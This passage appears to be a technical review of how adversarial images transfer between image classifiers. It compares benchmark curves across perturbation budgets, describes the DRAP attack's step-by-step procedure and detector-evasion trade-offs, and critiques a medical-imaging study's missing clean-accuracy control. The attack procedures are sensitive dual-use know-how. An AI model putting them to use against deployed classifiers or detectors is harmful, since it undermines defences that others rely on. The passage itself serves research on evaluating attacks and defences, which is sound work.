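The simple models also needed larger perturbations to fool them. Ranking source models by the smallest change that fools them would therefore favor the complex ones, whose adversarial examples transfer less well. Demontis and colleagues explain that a complex model's loss changes abruptly, which creates local maxima close to the original image. An attack can fool the source model there without getting near the target's decision boundary. Liu and colleagues' minimal transferable distortion avoids this problem by requiring the image to fool the target too.

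Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, failed at small budgets for a different reason. They were vulnerable to examples from most other models. In one tree, a branch classified the image as an "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about 7 on the 0–255 scale, which changed the tree's prediction. Raising the pixel by a single unit out of 255 would have been enough, so random noise could have had the same effect. A high transfer rate at a small budget therefore doesn't by itself show that the source model's gradient was useful.

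### Curves that run parallel and curves that cross

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) plots transfer against budget for a large collection of attacks on ImageNet, most of them using a ResNet-50 as the source. The eight budgets run from 0.01 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 to 20 on the 0–255 scale. The step size is always a tenth of the budget, so a larger budget makes each step longer without adding steps. In Dong and colleagues' curves for iterative attacks, by contrast, the number of steps grew with the budget.

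Success rises with ε for every attack, and most of the curves are nearly parallel, so an attack that leads by ten points at one budget leads by about as much at the others. In the invented example, the gap widens and then closes. The benchmark may not show this pattern because each point is an average over 17 networks of very different difficulty. The gap may be closing on the easy targets while it widens on the hard ones, which could keep the average steady.

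The averages also include some white-box success, so they are not pure transfer rates. The source network ResNet-50 is one of the 17 targets, so an attack that always fools it gets 5.9 points (1/17) from that alone. Attacks on several models at once use five source networks, all among the targets, and can get up to 29 points (5/17) this way. The rising curves still show that transfer grows with ε, because once an attack always fools its sources, its average can rise only if it fools other networks more often.

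Four attacks break the parallel pattern by transferring worse than most at small budgets and better at large ones. FIA and NAA suppress the internal features that the source model relies on to recognise the object and strengthen unimportant ones. DRA and IAA push the image away from what pictures with its true label usually look like. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such changes to an image's apparent content require a larger budget, whereas an ordinary attack can move the image across the nearest decision boundary with a tiny one.

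They illustrate this with a photograph of a dam. At ε = 0.01, LGV makes the target classify the dam as a groyne, a similar-looking structure, while the four exceptional attacks fail. At 0.04, those four also draw the target's attention away from the dam. With IAA at still larger budgets, the target's prediction changes to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble", and bubble-like patterns become visible in the picture. One photograph can't establish the explanation, but the curves cross whether or not it is correct, so a ranking of these attacks made at ε = 4 can be wrong at ε = 16.

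The benchmark also varied the iteration count, at ε = 0.03 (about 8) with a step size of 1. Most attacks without momentum were close to their best transfer at 50 steps and stayed there, while momentum attacks transferred best at 10 steps and then got worse. The decline seen at ε = 16 therefore also occurs at half that budget. The sweep started at 10 steps, so the true peak could be lower. Changing the step size brought three of the momentum attacks at 50 steps back to about their 10-step level or above it, so the decline doesn't depend on the number of steps alone.

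### Floors and ceilings at ε = 4 and ε = 16

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* shows most clearly how the target affects the curve, testing attacks on 31 target networks in four groups. The main comparisons all use five source architectures, two of them adversarially trained. The table shows three attacks, each run for the same number of steps at both budgets. MI-FGSM took ten steps, as did CWA, which searches for weaknesses that the source models share. DRAP, the paper's own attack, took 200.

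| Target networks | MI-FGSM, ε = 4 | MI-FGSM, ε = 16 | CWA, ε = 4 | CWA, ε = 16 | DRAP, ε = 4 | DRAP, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary convolutional | 55.1% | 89.5% | 59.6% | 96.6% | 80.3% | 99.6% |
| 7 ordinary transformer-type | 23.2% | 63.6% | 25.3% | 84.6% | 42.6% | 91.8% |
| 10 defended convolutional | 16.6% | 32.8% | 21.8% | 64.7% | 24.9% | 77.0% |
| 4 defended transformer-type | 13.3% | 25.5% | 19.2% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 70.4% |
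| All 31 | 30.1% | 57.1% | 34.5% | 78.9% | 46.2% | 86.8% |

On ordinary convolutional networks, DRAP's lead over MI-FGSM shrinks from 25 points at ε = 4 to 10 at ε = 16, because DRAP already succeeds on nearly every image. On defended convolutional networks, the lead grows from 8 points to 44 over the same range. No single budget suits all the targets. At ε = 16 the first group is too easy a test to separate strong attacks, and at ε = 4 the last two groups are so hard that every attack looks weak.

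The step size also changed between the columns, from 2 at ε = 4 to 1.6 at ε = 16, so each step covered half of the smaller budget and a tenth of the larger one. The larger relative step probably helped transfer at ε = 4, in which case the table understates how much the larger budget adds.

For most of the paper's other attacks, the iteration count also changed, from 200 at ε = 4 to 10 at ε = 16. SIA, which applies different random changes to different parts of the image, beats CWA by 45.1 to 34.5 per cent over all targets at ε = 4, but CWA beats SIA by 78.9 to 66.0 per cent at ε = 16. The larger budget might explain the reversal, but so might the drop in SIA's iteration count, since CWA's stayed the same.

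Much of the apparent transfer to defended networks at ε = 4 is probably error that would occur without an attack. One defended target, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, mislabels between 39.6 and 51.4 per cent of the images under 20 different attacks, and 13 of the 20 rates are below 42 per cent. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and Zheng and colleagues list another adversarially trained ResNet-50 that gets 36 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs wrong. If this target's error rate on unaltered images is about 40 per cent, the weakest attacks added almost nothing to it, and most of the rate for MI-FGSM (41.7 per cent at ε = 4, 50.2 at ε = 16) is due to the network rather than the attack.

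### The move to smaller budgets

The ceiling on success rates is one reason researchers moved to budgets of 8 and 4. At ε = 16, 11 of the 19 rival attacks in the DRAP comparison fooled the ordinary convolutional networks more than 90 per cent of the time, after only ten steps. At ε = 4, none of them reached 83 per cent, although most ran for 200 steps.

The other reason comes from defences that try to detect adversarial images before they reach the classifier. The paper's tests of a recent detector, EPS-AD, used images from ten attacks and measured AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

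| AUROC of the detector | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.910 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.873 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| SIA | 0.789 | 0.944 | 0.972 |
| DRAP | 0.884 | 0.942 | 0.906 |
| Mean of ten attacks | 0.862 | 0.942 | 0.945 |

Nearly all of the increase in average AUROC comes between budgets of 4 and 8. Between 8 and 16, detection gets harder for four of the ten attacks, including DRAP. Lowering the budget from 16 to 8 would therefore do little on average to help an attacker avoid this detector, but lowering it to 4 would help somewhat. The detection test used images computed on one adversarially trained transformer, not on the five source models of the transfer test, so an attacker can't determine the best compromise between transfer and detection just by comparing the two tables.

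### Why changing the source model rewards more steps

Five source models that stay the same throughout an attack give it the same five loss surfaces at every step. DRAP changes them. Before the attack, the researchers train each of the five networks for 40 more passes through the data and save the weights after every pass, which gives 200 models. The attack then proceeds one model at a time:

1. Take the next saved model, moving on to a different architecture each time.
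2. After the first 25 steps, look for a tiny change to the current adversarial image that most weakens the attack on this model. Five small steps of 0.1 on the 0–255 scale do this.
3. Compute the gradient at the weakened image.
4. Add the gradient to the running total, as in MI-FGSM, and move the adversarial image along the sign of the total.

The second step favours images that still fool the model after a slight shift. It contributes less to transfer than the variety of models does. At ε = 4, omitting it lowers the mean transfer rate from 46.1 to 43.6 per cent, which is still far above the 30.1 per cent that MI-FGSM reaches with five fixed models.

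DRAP uses more models as it takes more steps, so the iteration count has a different role here than in an ordinary attack. At ε = 16, its mean transfer rate was 69.1 per cent after 10 steps, 83.9 after 50, 85.6 after 100 and 86.8 after 200. With 10 steps it uses only two saved versions of each architecture, and its transfer rate is almost 10 points lower than CWA's. The later gains were largest where transfer was not already near 100 per cent. Between 50 and 200 steps, transfer to the ordinary convolutional networks rose from 99.1 to 99.6 per cent, while transfer to the defended transformers rose from 65.4 to 70.4.

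At ε = 8, DRAP also kept its lead as the number of steps grew, while attacks without momentum mostly levelled off at around 50 steps and momentum attacks with fixed sources generally declined after 10. DRAP uses momentum too. The paper's explanation for the difference is that gradients from very different models don't keep accumulating in one direction, so momentum steadies the attack without carrying it too far. Running DRAP's schedule with 200 copies of the same five models would test this explanation more directly.

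LGV took all its changing weights from one ResNet-50, and its transfer to Inception networks was falling by step 50. DRAP draws on convolutional and transformer-type networks with both ordinary and adversarial training, which may be why its transfer kept improving for longer. When the researchers removed all the ordinary convolutional models from the set, transfer to targets of that kind dropped from 80.3 to 47.8 per cent at ε = 4. Removing half of them made little difference, so it seems to matter mainly that the set includes some models of each kind.

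With 200 steps, DRAP computes 1,075 gradients per image, compared with 50 for ten steps of MI-FGSM on five models. It also requires training and storing the 200 models first.

### A medical-imaging study with an almost flat curve

These curves all rise with ε, but Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, found one that barely does. They attacked classifiers on four sets of medical images (tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays), using seven attacks at budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Over that range, the transfer success rate stayed within 75.5–79.0 per cent between convolutional networks and 91.4–92.8 per cent between transformers. They conclude that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size, and that papers should report image quality and distortion alongside attack success.

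The recommendation is sensible, but the flat curve probably has a simpler cause. Curl and colleagues count every image that the target misclassifies after the attack, even if the target also misclassified the original. They also say that all seven networks used weights trained on ImageNet "without fine-tuning". ImageNet's labels are things like dog breeds and household objects, so a network trained only on them has never learned to tell one skin lesion from another. If the researchers replaced its output layer with an untrained one of the right size, it would be more or less guessing. Even without an attack, a uniform guess is wrong 80 per cent of the time with the five retina labels, 86 per cent with the seven skin labels and 89 per cent with the nine tissue labels.

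The high error rate at ε = 0 is an inference, because the paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered images. It fails if the networks did learn the medical labels first, but it would explain several of the results. Six of the seven attacks have almost the same average transfer rate, between 80.5 and 81.4 per cent, although they include both FGSM and momentum attacks, which differed by more than 20 points in Dong and colleagues' tests. On the source models, where the gradients are exact, the iterative attacks still reach at least 97.7 per cent. One would expect this pattern if most images were misclassified before the attack, and the attack could change the remaining correct predictions on the source model but seldom on other models.

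The seventh attack is the exception, with a transfer rate of 92.3 per cent. It combines the gradients of all the networks in the target's family, apparently including the target itself. If so, the rate labelled "black-box" is a white-box rate, which would explain why it is only 1.1 points below the rate on the source models.

A high starting error could also hide a strong effect of the budget. Suppose the targets mislabel 75 per cent of the unaltered images. A total error of 75.5 per cent at ε = 2 then means the attack overturned 2 per cent of the correct answers (0.5 of the remaining 25 points), and a total error of 79.0 per cent means it overturned 16 per cent (4 of the 25). The attack would be eight times as effective, while the published curve rose by 3.5 points. The 75 per cent is an assumption, but any starting error close to the lowest point of the curve has a similar effect.

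The attack settings are a less likely explanation. All the iterative attacks took ten steps, and the paper gives no step size. If the step were fixed at 1, budgets of 16 and 32 would produce the same images, which could flatten the right-hand end of the curve for these attacks. It couldn't flatten the stretch from 2 to 8, and it doesn't apply to FGSM, which uses the whole budget in one step. Curl and colleagues also describe considerable loss of image quality at the larger budgets, so the perturbations did grow.

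### Random noise of the same size

Results with random noise are another reason to doubt the flat curve. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the inputs of five ImageNet networks, error rates rose from at most 2.6 per cent at an RMSD of 4.9 to at least 33.5 per cent at 36.5. FGSM at ε = 32 has an RMSD close to 32, so a working classifier should make many more errors at ε = 32 than at ε = 2, even if the attack's direction were no better than random. Classifiers of medical images may respond differently to noise, but a rise of only 3.5 points over that range fits better with networks that classified few images correctly to begin with.

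The same measurements indicate how much of the success rate in an ordinary transfer experiment could come from plain damage to the picture. An attack at ε = 4 can't have an RMSD above 4, and noise of that size hardly affects these networks. At ε = 16, the amount of damage depends on the attack. PGD's RMSD was about 10 in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, so the errors from noise would fall between those measured at 4.9 and at 14.4. At 14.4, the worst of the five networks had an error rate of 12.1 per cent. FGSM's RMSD is close to 16, so the errors would be a little higher than at 14.4. At ε = 25.5, random signs alone had succeeded on up to 39.1 per cent of images sent to commercial services. These figures can't replace a control on the actual targets.

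A fair noise control has to match the attack's RMSD as well as its ε. Moving every pixel value up or down by 16 at random gives an RMSD of about 16, while PGD's is 10 at the same ε. This noise would be a fair control for FGSM, but it would make PGD look less effective than it is.

Subtracting the noise error rate from the transfer rate also understates the attack, because the difference is still a share of all images, including those that noise alone fools. In Liu and colleagues' test at an RMSD of about 23, the attack fooled 80 per cent of images and noise about 23 per cent, a difference of 57 points. If the attack also fools every image that noise fools, it succeeds on 57 of every 77 images that noise does not fool, or 74 per cent.

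The control that needs the least compute is ε = 0, which means running the unaltered images through each target once. In the medical study, this would have shown directly how many of the errors were there before the attack.
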